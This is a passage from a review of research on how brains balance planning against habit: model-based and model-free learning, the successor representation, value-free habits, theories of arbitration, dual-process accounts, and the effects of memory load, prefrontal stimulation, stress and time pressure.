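Other evidence limits this conclusion. Castro Rodrigues (2022) found that people who had to work out the task for themselves began by repeating whatever choice had just been rewarded, and became strongly model-based once someone explained the structure. People without a model may therefore have little choice but to learn from reward directly. A story in the instructions gives them the model, but rats and monkeys get no such instructions. The two-step analysis can also overestimate planning. In *A note on the analysis of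 two-stage task results* (2018), Feher da Silva and Hare showed that modest changes to the design can make purely model-free players produce the pattern that researchers normally take as proof of a model. A value of w from a two-step experiment is thus hard to interpret without knowing what the players thought the rules were.

### Outcomes without search

Some learners fall between the two procedures. The best-known intermediate case is the *successor representation*, which stores where an action tends to lead, separately from what those places are worth. Let M(s, a, s′) be the number of later visits to state s′ that the learner expects after taking action a in state s, usually with distant visits counting for less. The value of the action is then

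Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) × R(s′).

The learner corrects M using prediction errors about which states it reaches, much as a model-free learner corrects its values using prediction errors about reward. After training, a rat that presses the lever nearly always ends up with the food, so M(S0, press, S3) is close to 1. When the food loses its value, R(S3) becomes 0, and so does the product of M(S0, press, S3) and R(S3). The rat stops pressing at once, without any search.

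The successor representation can give the wrong value when the path to the food changes. Suppose the experimenter puts the rat directly in front of a full magazine and lets it discover that the flap is now locked. A learner that searches from the lever would find that pressing leads to a locked flap, and would value pressing at 0. In the successor representation, M would still be close to 1 because the rat has not yet gone from the lever to the locked flap, so the value of pressing would stay at 1.

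Outcome devaluation alone therefore can't show that an animal plans. A rat with a successor representation would count as goal-directed by Dolan and Dayan's two criteria, but it doesn't compute the consequences step by step, and it chooses wrongly when a later step changes. "Goal-directed" describes how an action responds to changes in its outcome, and more than one computation can produce that response.

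### Habits without values

Equating habits with model-free learning has a similar weakness. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that many psychologists, from William James in 1890 to recent habit researchers, have thought that habits form through repetition, whether or not the action was rewarded. A model-free learner, by contrast, learns only from reward. In a doctoral thesis, Collingwood (2025) describes the same mismatch between experimenters, who define habits as independent of reward, and modellers, who mostly build them from reward prediction errors.

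A value-free habit needs only a strength H for each action in each situation:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [A − H(s, a)].

A is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the others. The term in square brackets is an *action prediction error*, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly the situation predicted it. The equation does not include reward, so with α at 0.1, twenty presses in a row raise the strength of pressing from 0 to about 0.88, whatever the lever delivers.

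Stored values and repetition strengths both resist devaluation, but if reward stops and the animal keeps pressing for some other reason, each press lowers the stored value and raises the repetition strength.

Mice appear to have a dopamine signal of the second kind. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right for a reward depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. In the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere and hardly reacted to reward. The signal shrank as the mice learned which way to go, and it was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice for the same sound on the previous trial. It jumped when white noise replaced a familiar sound, but did not change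 significantly when rewards were larger or smaller than usual.

The team then used light to trigger dopamine release in that region as the mice made their choices. Over a session the mice became more likely to make the stimulated choice, although stimulation on a given trial did not affect the choice on that trial. The same stimulation at the moment of reward had no effect. So the dopamine signal seems to strengthen the link between a sound and a movement, without making the outcome more attractive.

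A process like this could not learn the task alone because it would only repeat the mouse's early random choices. In simulations by Greenstreet and colleagues, a learner driven by reward found the right responses, and repetition then strengthened them and sped up learning. The mice followed a similar course. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but it consistently disturbed the mice's choices once they were getting more than about 65% right. These experiments tested choices guided by sounds, so extending the explanation to a rat that keeps pressing for unwanted food relies on the models.

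Dopamine also isn't specific to reward learning. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats that were learning to predict one neutral cue from another. It tracked errors in those predictions as well as errors about reward. A model consists of this kind of knowledge about which event follows which.

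| What the learner stores | When the outcome loses its value | When a later step changes |
|---|---|---|
| Each step, and the worth of each outcome (tree search) | Adjusts at once | Adjusts at once |
| Where each action usually ends up (successor representation) | Adjusts at once | Adjusts after going through the sequence again |
| One value per action (model-free) | Adjusts after the action leads to the outcome again | Adjusts after going through the sequence again |
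| How often it took each action (value-free habit) | Adjusts only if something else changes what it does | Adjusts only if something else changes what it does |

### How much of the division holds up

Collins and Cockburn think the contrast between model-based and model-free learning has become too dominant. Each label covers several computations. A planner must recognise its situation, know what leads to what, judge what outcomes are worth, search, and act on the result. A fault in any of these makes its behaviour look model-free, so a drug or brain injury that lowers a person's w might have impaired any of them. The two procedures may also share some components. Both need a way to assign a value to a slice of apple, and a rule for how often to try something other than the best-looking option. Simple memory-based strategies, such as repeating a choice after a win and changing after a loss,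 can also look model-free when the analysis considers only model-based and model-free learning.

Comparisons between people support part of the criticism. People who are more sensitive to outcomes in devaluation tests also tend to have higher model-based weights, as expected if the two measures overlap. Researchers have had much more trouble linking habits to the model-free weight. If that weight measured habit, people should also form habits easily in the laboratory, since model-free influences appear in nearly every two-step experiment with the usual instructions. The failed attempts to produce habits through overtraining suggest that they don't.

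The distinction between the two computations is still sound. A system either works out an action's value from its consequences when it chooses or retrieves something stored from earlier experience, and the two methods respond differently when the world changes. The rat lesion findings also stand, because they show that sensitivity to outcomes and its absence depend on different brain areas, whichever algorithm each area runs. It is less safe to equate the psychologists' "habitual" and "goal-directed" with the modellers' "model-free" and "model-based". A habit may rest on stored values, on repetition or on a planner's mistake, and a goal-directed action may involve no search.

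This affects any account of how the brain chooses between the two processes. Daw and colleagues' 2005 theory compares the uncertainty in each process's estimate of an action's value, which makes sense if both processes estimate that value. A repetition strength isn't an estimate of value, so it can't be a more or less accurate estimate of what the food is worth.

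## How the brain might settle which process controls an action

Search and stored values both estimate the reward that an action will eventually bring, and the two estimates can disagree. In 2005 Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain then goes by the more accurate estimate. Later theories base the choice on recent mistakes, lost time or mental effort instead, and some models of the brain have no separate mechanism for comparing the two processes.

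### The more certain estimate wins

In the 2005 theory, search and stored values each provide an estimate of every action's value, along with a *variance*, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the true value. For each action, only the estimate with the lower variance is used. The animal then chooses among the actions by a formula like the one in the two-step analysis, which makes actions with higher values more likely.

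Variance here measures how uncertain the animal is about an action's value, not how random the payoff is. An animal that knows a lever pays out on exactly half of all presses is certain of the lever's value, even though it can't predict each payout. The comparison happens separately for each action in each state, so a rat can press the lever based on a stored value and then check the food magazine based on a planning search.

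In the theory, both processes start out equally uncertain, but search becomes less uncertain than the stored values early in training. As in the four-state lever task, search can use a new observation immediately to evaluate every earlier step, while the stored values update one step back at a time. The stored value of pressing is therefore still a poor estimate after a few trials.

Further training reduces both variances, but neither reaches zero, because the theory assumes that the world can change and that old observations become less relevant. If this were the only source of error, search would always have the lower variance, since it makes better use of the observations that are still relevant. But search also makes mistakes because real decision trees have too many branches to follow and the brain has to leave some out. Daw and colleagues represent these mistakes as noise that grows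 with every step of the search. Looking up a stored value adds almost no noise.

Suppose, for illustration, that each search step adds 0.005 to the variance, and that the rest of the variance for search comes from incomplete knowledge of the task. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food and looking in the magazine is one.

| Stage and action | Variance of stored value | Variance of search | Which value counts |
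|---|---|---|---|
| Early, pressing the lever | 0.040 | 0.015 + 0.010 = 0.025 | Search |
| Late, pressing the lever | 0.008 | 0.001 + 0.010 = 0.011 | Stored value |
| Late, looking in the magazine | 0.008 | 0.001 + 0.005 = 0.006 | Search |

With these figures, a rat trained for a long time keeps pressing the lever for food it no longer wants, but its visits to the magazine still depend on whether it wants the food.

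A second lever that delivers a different food spreads the same amount of experience over more states and actions, so each estimate rests on fewer recent observations. This adds more uncertainty to stored values than to search, because stored values use observations less efficiently. If the variance of stored values for pressing levelled off at 0.016 instead of 0.008, and that of search at 0.013 instead of 0.011, search would still control the press after long training. The theory thus explains why Colwill and Rescorla's rats stayed sensitive to devaluation. Daw and colleagues simulated the one-lever and two-action tasks hundreds of times each, and the results matched the rat experiments on the effects of training, closeness to the food and the number of actions.

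Much of this success depends on the noise, because no habit would form in the simulated lever task without it, and its size is assumed rather than measured. The theory also predicts that overtraining produces habits, which experimenters have struggled to show in people. The theory's explanation of the two-lever result may partly account for that failure, since the snack experiments gave people two keys and two rewards.

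Tests of its predictions could still prove the theory by Daw and colleagues wrong. In certain experiments, rats press less for a devalued food only if they have tasted it since it lost its value. The usual explanation is that the goal-directed process has to learn the new value by tasting. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting makes the search estimate more certain, so that it controls the action in place of the stored value. If they are right, rats with damage to the stored-value system should press less even without tasting the food first. The theory also predicts that stored values should do relatively well in tasks where one state leads at random to many others, and search in tasks where many states lead to one.

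In this theory, both processes finish their calculations before the comparison, so the overridden process still has a preference, though the animal does not act on it. An overtrained rat's search would rate pressing as worthless even as the rat pressed. Daw and colleagues therefore expect activity in the brain areas behind each process to reflect that process's preference, including while the other process directs behaviour. Changing the amount of training, or the distance to the food, should switch which area's activity matches what the animal does.

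### Reliability from recent mistakes

Keeping a variance for every action takes a lot of calculation, even though the mechanism is meant to save calculation. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, proposed a measure that needs less calculation, based on how wrong each process has recently been. For stored values, these errors are reward prediction errors, the δ of the earlier formula. For search, they are *state prediction errors*, which measure how unexpected the resulting state was. If the model gives a 90% chance of the pink screen after A, the pink screen produces a small error and the blue screen a large one.

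The theory turns reliability into a weight P on model-based values, with 1 − P on model-free values. At each moment, a fraction u of the model-free weight moves to the model-based side and a fraction v of the model-based weight moves back:

change in P = u(1 − P) − vP.

The weight P stops changing when it equals u/(u + v). The fraction u shrinks as the stored values become more reliable, and v shrinks as the model becomes more reliable. If u is 0.3 and v is 0.1, P settles at 0.75. If the screens then start to appear at random, the model's predictions fail. In that case v might rise to 0.6, and P would fall to one third.

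Here the same weight applies to all actions, whereas Daw and colleagues compare the two processes separately for each action. The two values are also combined, so each process partly controls the action.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, tested an extended version of the theory on 24 people. On each trial, they made two choices to win a silver, red or blue token. The cash value of each token changed on every trial, so a choice that had just paid well might now lead to a nearly worthless token. In some blocks of trials, a choice led to one of two pictures 90% of the time and to the other 10% of the time. In other blocks, the two pictures were equally likely. The second choice had either two or four options.

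According to the fitted model, people relied less on planning when the transitions were random, as the theory predicts. Kim and colleagues expected four options to reduce planning too, because there is more to calculate. Instead people planned more, unless the transitions were also random, in which case they relied on stored values more than either change alone would explain. The increase in planning agrees with what Daw and colleagues propose for rats with two levers. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, extra options leave fewer observations for each stored value, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more calculation from the effect of less experience. One of the 117 versions of the theory they compared clearly fitted best, but the weights on planning are estimated from that version rather than observed directly.

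Both studies scanned people's brains for signs of a mechanism that compares the processes. Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, low on the outer side of the frontal lobes, followed the reliability of search and of stored values, and most closely followed whichever was higher. Kim and colleagues also found that these signals were weaker when there were four options. They found a signal for the weighted blend of the two values in another part of the prefrontal cortex.

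A mechanism that compares two processes would need signals of this kind, but a region that registers general confidence in the current decision might produce similar signals. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* reports activity in an overlapping part of the right prefrontal cortex when people balance what they learn from others against what they learn for themselves. The region may therefore weigh sources of information in general, if it weighs them at all. Kim and colleagues say it is unknown how neurons there would use these signals to settle which process takes control.

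Lee and colleagues also studied how the region's connections with other areas changed. *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator*, an account of the study from their university, Caltech, reports changes in connections with areas involved in habits but not with areas involved in goal-directed learning. O'Doherty suggests that habit may be the default, and that the prefrontal region makes people more goal-directed by inhibiting it, like braking a car that is in drive. Coutureau and Killcross found evidence for the reverse in overtrained rats, where silencing the infralimbic cortex released a goal-directed process that had been suppressed. The studies differ in species, brain region and amount of training, so both could be true, but the direction of control is not settled.

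Brain scans can't show that a region causes the shift between processes, but lesion studies come closer. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* reanalyses the choices of monkeys with brain damage, which had to work out whether reward followed a picture or a direction of movement. Damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, lowered the starting weight in the arbitration between these two ways of learning. It also left the monkeys shifting towards the right way of learning at about the same speed as they shifted away from it. This is causal evidence that an animal's brain contains something that adjusts such weights, but neither process was a planner.

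### Whether thinking is worth the time

In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) treat search as accurate but slow. An animal could spend the same time collecting rewards by habit, so it should search only when better information is likely to be worth more than the rewards it would miss.

Their rule calculates this benefit from stored values alone. Suppose the stored value of lever A is 0.6 and that of lever B is 0.5, but the true value of A is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. If the rat finds out that A is worth 0.8, it presses A, as it would have done anyway. If it finds out that A is worth 0.4, it switches to B and gains 0.1. The average gain from searching is therefore 0.1 × ½ = 0.05. If a search takes two seconds and the rat has lately been earning 0.01 per second, it gives up 0.02 by searching, so the search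 is worthwhile.

After more training, the possible values of A narrow to 0.55 and 0.65. Both are better than B, so the information is worth nothing and the rat presses A by habit. But if B is also worth 0.6, the rat would gain 0.05 by switching whenever A turned out to be 0.55. The information is then worth 0.025, more than the rat loses by searching, so the rat keeps searching however long it trains. In Keramati and colleagues' account, a close decision keeps the animal goal-directed, so their explanation of the two-lever experiments differs from that of Daw and colleagues.

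In Keramati and colleagues' simulation of a single lever, the animal stopped searching after about 100 trials. Devaluation therefore changed its choices at once after 40 trials but not after 240. In the test without food, the simulated animal eventually returned to searching, because its average reward rate fell and it lost less by taking time to search. Keramati and colleagues also suggest that the slowly varying background level of dopamine carries the average reward rate. If so, raising that level should make an animal more habitual at once, without new learning.

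The best evidence for this account is how long decisions take. In Daw and colleagues' model, search runs on every trial, whichever process controls the action, so practice should not make decisions faster. But rats at the junction of a maze pause and look one way and then the other, and they do this much less after long training. In one experiment, people who had to work out when to touch a screen responded slowly while looking for the rule, faster once they had found it, and slowly again after it reversed. The movement took the same time throughout. People also take longer to choose among more alternatives, but with enough practice the difference disappears.

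A single process could produce some of these results, because choices between nearly equal stored values might take longer. Keramati and colleagues reply that people who have just heard the rules of a task respond slowly but correctly from the start, before they have any stored values to use. However, decision time in their simulation grows linearly with the number of options, while in people it grows logarithmically.

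A more serious weakness is that the rule assumes search always returns the true value, so it calls for search even when the animal has a poor model of the task. Keramati and colleagues proposed to test this by training rats briefly in a maze and then making the location of the food unpredictable, which should make planning less accurate without affecting stored values. Their rule implies that the rats would keep planning. Kim and colleagues' results in people suggest otherwise, since players relied less on planning when their model's predictions became unreliable.

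Keramati and colleagues also worked out what happens after long training with both levers available at once. They compared their theory with that of Daw and colleagues and with Dickinson's. In Dickinson's theory, an animal stays goal-directed only while it experiences that changes in its responding change the reward.

| After long training | Dickinson | Daw and colleagues | Keramati and colleagues |
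|---|---|---|---|
| One lever | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two levers, different foods of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Two levers, same food | Habit | Either | Goal-directed |
| Two levers, foods of very different value | Habit | Goal-directed | Habit |

The existing rat data covered only the top two rows, where all three theories agree. As of 2011, nobody had run the experiments in the other two rows.

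### Whether thinking is worth the effort

People who can choose between tasks tend to pick the one that needs less mental control, though payment can overcome this reluctance. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, argue that planning also takes mental effort that people would rather avoid, and that people plan when it earns enough extra reward to justify the effort.

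Suppose planning earns an average of 5.5 points per trial and stored values earn 5.0, while the effort of planning counts as a loss of 0.8 points. Planning is then worth 4.7, less than stored values. If every reward becomes five times as large, planning is worth 27.5 − 0.8 = 26.7 and stored values 25, so planning is the better choice. In a task where both methods earn 5.0, planning is the worse choice however large the rewards are.

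The original two-step task is close to that last case. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, by Kool, Cushman and Gershman, describes simulations in which players that planned more did not earn more. Among 197 people who played the task, the correlation between planning and earnings was 0.10 and not significant. The first choice matters relatively little in that task, and a single win or loss gives little information about the payout probabilities, which keep drifting.

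*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* therefore introduced a new version. Each trial begins in one of two starting states. In both, the player's choice determines which of the same two places they reach, where they collect a number of points that drifts over time. A player who relies on stored values learns separately for each starting state, but a planner who finds that one place now yields many points can use this from either. Among 184 people who played this version, planning and points earned correlated at 0.55.

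In the stakes experiment, a cue at the start of each trial told players whether its points would count once or five times. Ninety-eight people played the new version. In an analysis that let every setting of the model vary with the stakes, their median weight on planning was 0.65 on low-stakes trials and 0.87 on high-stakes trials. Among the hundred people who played the original task with the same cues, the medians were 0.17 and 0.31, but individual weights varied widely and the stakes had no reliable effect (p = 0.63). The difference between the two experiments was significant (p = 0.014).

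The comparison matters because people might simply try harder whenever a lot of money is at stake. If so, they should also have planned more at high stakes in the original task, where planning would have gained them nothing. They did not reliably do so, although they had noticed the cues, since their choices followed the computed values more consistently when the stakes were high.

One reason for caution is that the weight on planning has the problem described in the previous section, that a planner with a mistaken idea of the task can look model-free. High stakes might also make people apply a model more carefully without changing how often they use it. A separate analysis of repeated choices found that high stakes strengthened the model-based pattern in the new task, but it did not find the weakening of the model-free pattern that direct competition would suggest. However, Kool and colleagues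 showed in simulations that this analysis would usually miss such a weakening.

The result is a problem for theories based on uncertainty or reliability. Multiplying the points by five makes neither process's predictions more accurate, so those theories predict no shift between the two. Keramati and colleagues' rule could be adapted more easily. If the stakes multiply the stored values, they also multiply the benefit of better information, while the average reward rate hardly changes within one trial. But the rule treats the planner as perfectly informed, so it would predict more planning in the original task too.

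Kool and colleagues also raise the problem of infinite regress. If the brain has to calculate carefully whether a careful calculation is worthwhile, it may need another calculation to decide whether the first is worthwhile, and so on, which would use up the effort it was trying to save. Keramati and colleagues partly answer this, since their estimate uses a simple formula and doesn't require running the planner. Kool and colleagues go further and propose that people learn a value for each way of deciding, based on the rewards it has brought in a particular task minus the mental effort it takes. The choice between planning and habit would then depend on stored values. Held, Lesage and colleagues, in *When models matter*, tested whether people can learn which strategy to use from a task's demands, and concluded that these demands guide the choice.

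None of the accounts explains all the findings. Learned values for whole strategies fit the stakes experiment, but they don't explain why an overtrained rat presses the lever by habit and then checks the magazine in a goal-directed way, unless the rat learns such values separately for each step. The time-based account explains why decisions speed up with practice, and the reliability account explains why people stop planning when their model fails. The accounts could be combined. Kool and colleagues suggest adding a preference for reliable predictions to their own cost-benefit account.

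The accounts also disagree about whether a habit ever overrides a plan. Under Keramati and colleagues' rule, the planner doesn't run when its information isn't worth the time, so it has no preference for the habit to override. Kim and colleagues assume that both processes calculate throughout, because they found no sign in their players' choices that planning had stopped. But they suspect that planning would eventually stop in everyday life, since relying on habit saves no effort if the planner keeps running. The shorter decision times after practice suggest the same.

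### Whether the brain needs a referee

These theories describe two processes that can control an action and a rule for choosing between them. The brain need not have a separate part that applies the rule, though Daw and colleagues suggested the infralimbic cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex as candidates.

In a simulation in *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning* (Farrell and Toyoizumi, 2026), the planner's memory determines which process controls an action. The simulated animal moves through a branching set of states, and its planner can remember only some of the links between them. If the planner remembers what an action leads to, it calculates the action's value. Otherwise, the animal uses a stored value. No step compares the reliability of the two, so control depends on which links the planner remembers. Remembering the links that had led to reward worked better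 while the reward stayed in place, but remembering the links near the start, wherever they led, worked better just after it moved. The best choice of links to remember therefore depends on how often the reward moves.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, go further and do without two separate processes during a task. They trained a recurrent neural network, whose internal signals carry over from one moment to the next so that it can keep track of recent events. At each step the network received its current observation, last action and last reward. A model-free method adjusted its parameters over a long series of related problems, as dopamine is thought to adjust connections in the brain. The researchers then froze the parameters and tested the network on new problems, so any further learning had to take place in its internal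 signals.

The frozen network still learned. Given repeated choices between two options with unknown payouts, it tried both and gradually settled on the better one. It adapted faster when payouts changed quickly than when they were stable, as people do, although it had no built-in mechanism for adjusting its learning speed. On a version of the two-step task, it behaved like a model-based player, switching to the other first choice after a win by the rare route. Its reward prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based learner (r² = 0.89) and were unrelated to those of a model-free learner.

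Model-free training had therefore produced model-based behaviour, but the network may not have searched. In this version of the task, the two final states swapped between a high and a low chance of reward, so the network could have stored a first choice for each case, as Miranda and colleagues suggested their monkeys might. Wang and colleagues found that earlier trials influenced the network's choices in a pattern also seen in rats, which rules out one model-free alternative, but this is evidence about the network's behaviour, not the calculation inside it.

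Other networks can choose to do more computation before acting. In a 2024 model by Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, a recurrent network navigating a maze could pause to simulate a route before it moved. It learned to do so when the benefit was worth the delay, and its pauses resembled people's thinking times in the same task. Chen, Callaway and colleagues, in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, trained a recurrent network to choose its own calculations by weighing the benefit of each against the resources it would use. In simple choices, the network came close to the best possible strategy and reproduced activity patterns from the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques. In tasks with several steps, it planned in ways characteristic of people.

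In networks like these, the same circuit selects actions and controls whether planning happens first. A scan of such a circuit might still show a signal that follows the reliability of planning, because the network would need that information. The prefrontal findings therefore don't settle whether the brain has a separate system that chooses between planning and habit. A better test would be to disrupt dopamine signals while an animal first learns tasks that involve planning. This should prevent model-based control from developing if Wang and colleagues are right that dopamine-driven learning builds the prefrontal cortex's ability to act on a model.

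## When deliberation governs what people do

The theories of arbitration grew out of experiments with rats pressing levers and people choosing symbols for small payments. Psychologists who study reasoning reached a similar division by a different route. In their *dual-process theories*, one kind of thinking is fast and intuitive and another is slow and deliberate. Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularized the labels System 1 and System 2 for them.

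*Deliberation* is step-by-step thinking, such as choosing an action by working out its consequences. People usually need it to solve a popular puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, many people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

### Competing or intervening

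Dual-process theories disagree about how intuition and deliberation interact. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, sort them into two groups. In parallel-competitive theories, such as Steven Sloman's, both processes start together, both contribute, and the mind resolves any conflict between them. In default-interventionist theories, intuition supplies an answer first, and deliberation may or may not replace it. Evans and Stanovich hold a theory of the second type, as did Kahneman.

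The two versions explain a person's answer of "10 cents" differently. If the processes run in parallel, deliberation may have reached 5 cents and been overridden by intuition. If deliberation only steps in sometimes, it may never have started, leaving no second answer to override. Similarly, search always runs in Daw and colleagues' theory of arbitration but only sometimes in Keramati and colleagues'. An observer can't tell from the answer alone which account is right.

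Evans and Stanovich define deliberate thinking, which they call Type 2, by two features. It relies heavily on working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it, and it allows hypothetical thinking, which means considering a possibility without confusing it with reality. Type 1 processes run automatically once triggered and don't need working memory. Type 1 thinking is often fast or biased and Type 2 thinking slow or correct, but not always. Both researchers have stopped using the terms System 1 and System 2 because they suggest that the brain has exactly two systems. Type 1 covers many kinds of process, and habits are only one of them.

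### Do the two systems match planning and stored values?

Researchers who use the two-step task often treat the two divisions as one. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, for example, equates the fast, automatic system with model-free learning and the slow, deliberate one with model-based learning. Dolan and Dayan are more careful and describe the many versions of the distinction as only partly compatible.

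Planning matches deliberate thinking better than habit matches intuitive thinking. To compute where an action leads, a planner has to represent situations that don't exist yet, which is hypothetical thinking in Evans and Stanovich's sense. But people also deliberate about things that involve no choice of action, such as whether a proof is valid. Habit is a poor match for intuition because its stored values come from past reward, and it is hard to see what reward would have taught anyone to answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem.

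David Melnikoff and John Bargh reject the division of mental processes into two types. Psychologists commonly assume that processes of one type are conscious, intentional, controllable and demanding of mental capacity, and that processes of the other type are none of these. In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh restate their case that psychologists should drop this typology because nobody has shown that the four features correlate, there are good reasons to think they don't, and the features themselves are incoherent. Their example, quoted in the forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, is the first answer people give to the bat-and-ball problem. They argue that this answer is uncontrollable, because no experimental manipulation has got people to produce a different one, but also intentional, because it comes only to someone who intends to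 solve the problem, so it has a feature of each type.

Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and colleagues replied that this criticism targets a view current theorists have already given up. They argued that a dual-process theory needs only one defining contrast, and that the other features on the list can vary. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a defining feature is useless for prediction if it correlates with nothing else. They also quoted passages in which their critics still describe intuition as fast and effortless and deliberation as slow and demanding.

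Melnikoff and Bargh seem right that the long list is unreliable. The speed of an answer, for example, doesn't show whether a person planned or acted from habit. But a theory of control only needs to identify what planning depends on, and experimenters can test that directly by taking away one resource at a time.

### Occupying working memory

In *The Curse of Planning* (2013), Otto, Gershman and colleagues added a memory task to some trials of the two-step task. On those trials, people had to remember two numbers that differed in value and printed size. After the payout, a prompt asked which side had shown the number with the larger value, or the larger print. According to Kool and colleagues, choices on these trials relied strongly on stored values and showed virtually no influence of planning. The same people planned on the trials without the memory task, so the balance between planning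 and stored values shifted from one trial to the next.

A memory load interferes less with planning when people know the task well. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) used the same pair of tasks over three days. On the first day, the memory load lowered w, the weight on planning, by 0.12 in a group of 22 people. Another 23 people practised the two-step task alone for two days and first had the memory load on the third, when their w was no lower with the load than without it. In the group that practised with the load throughout, w under load rose by 0.32 between the first day and the third.

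This directly challenges the idea that planning is by nature slow and effortful. Economides and colleagues offer several explanations. The calculation may become more efficient or move to other brain areas, or the rest of the task, such as recognising the pictures, may take up less capacity. People may also learn to do the calculation at the end of each trial and store the result for the next choice, in which case the planner would still shape that choice, but in advance.

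The load experiments also leave some doubt about what takes over when planning fails. In the study by Economides and colleagues, players under load learned less from the latest reward and chose more randomly, and one analysis found no reliable sign of model-free influence. The difference from trials without load was not significant, and the researchers draw no strong conclusion from it. So load may weaken planning without putting habit in control. A player who loses track of which route led to the last win would also look less model-based, like the confused planner that Feher da Silva and Hare simulated.

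### Disturbing the prefrontal cortex

Magnetic stimulation from a coil held against the scalp can make the cortex beneath it less excitable for about twenty minutes. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) tested 25 people on three days. They stimulated a different site each day, either the right or left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes) or, as a control, the top of the head. The volunteers then played 201 trials of the two-step task.

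Stimulating the right prefrontal site weakened the model-based pattern compared with the control site (p = 0.01). Stimulating the left prefrontal site had no overall effect on planning, though people with a larger working memory kept more model-based control afterward (r = 0.53). Model-free influence did not change significantly after stimulation at either prefrontal site.

This is causal evidence, but it is weaker than the title suggests. The effects of stimulating the right and left sites did not differ significantly (p = 0.13), so the experiment doesn't show that the right side is special. It also doesn't show whether the stimulation damaged the plan or only reduced the plan's influence over the choice. Smittenaar and colleagues suggest that the stimulation made the planner's predictions less certain, and that the brain then gave them less weight, as Daw and colleagues' theory implies.

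Differences between people are consistent with this. According to Kool and colleagues, children show almost no model-based control in the two-step task, and it develops through adolescence. Adults who do badly on tests that require resisting a misleading response also plan less. Both groups might understand the instructions less well, so these correlations add little to the experimental evidence.

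### Stress

For some years, stress looked like one of the clearest conditions under which people fall back on habit. In 2009 Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf put some volunteers under acute stress before all of them learned which symbols to choose for two different foods. The volunteers then ate one of the foods until they were full. The stressed volunteers kept choosing the symbol for that food, while the others chose it less. The effect was large (F(1, 56) = 13.7, p < 0.001). A 2010 study found a similar result when the stress came after learning.

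*Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* (Smeets, Ashton and colleagues, 2023) repeated both studies with preregistered plans and larger groups, 80 people in one and 95 in the other. Volunteers in the stress groups held a hand in water at 2 °C for up to three minutes while an experimenter filmed and criticised them. The others used lukewarm water and had no audience. Everyone learned to choose symbols that delivered sips of chocolate milk or orange juice, ate chocolate pudding or oranges until full, and then chose again when neither drink was available.

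The cold water raised stress and eating the food made it less pleasant, but neither the stressed nor the relaxed group chose the devalued drink less often than the other drink. Since even the relaxed volunteers ignored the change in value, there was no goal-directed behaviour for stress to disrupt. The replications therefore show that the method does not reliably produce the baseline it needs, not that stress has no effect. The attempts to overtrain people with snacks had the same problem. Smeets and colleagues suspect that being full of pudding made both drinks less appealing.

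Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, tested the effect of stress on habits without using food. Their 129 volunteers first learned which key would turn each picture's background blue or orange. Half then went through one of two standard stress procedures, such as a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of a jury. The volunteers next practised one fixed key for each of eight pictures over 784 trials with money at stake. In the final test they had to produce a given colour, sometimes with the trained key and sometimes with the other one. Stress made no detectable difference to how much the trained key interfered, whether people had learned it to win money or to avoid losing it. A sample this large would almost certainly have revealed a medium-sized effect.

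Other studies have found a shift towards habit only in people who had a strong hormonal response to stress, had low working memory capacity or were also under long-term stress. Zwosta and colleagues took hormonal response and long-term stress into account and still found no shift. If acute stress does weaken deliberate control, it probably does so only for some people in some tasks, and the 2009 result is not a safe basis for a general rule.

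### Too little time to think

Habits that don't show up in unhurried tests can appear when people have to act fast. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) taught people the correct responses to four stimuli. According to Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, some people practised for a single session and others over four days. The correct responses to two of the stimuli then changed. In the test, people had to respond exactly on the last of four evenly spaced tones. The stimulus appeared at an unpredictable moment before that tone, which let the experimenters set how long each person had to prepare.

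When people had little time to prepare, those with four days of practice gave the old response more often than those with one session, but the difference disappeared when they had more time. Several teams have replicated this effect of preparation time. Overtrained people also need longer to produce the new response, even when they get it right. This delay suggests that the old response becomes active and interferes while they prepare the new one.

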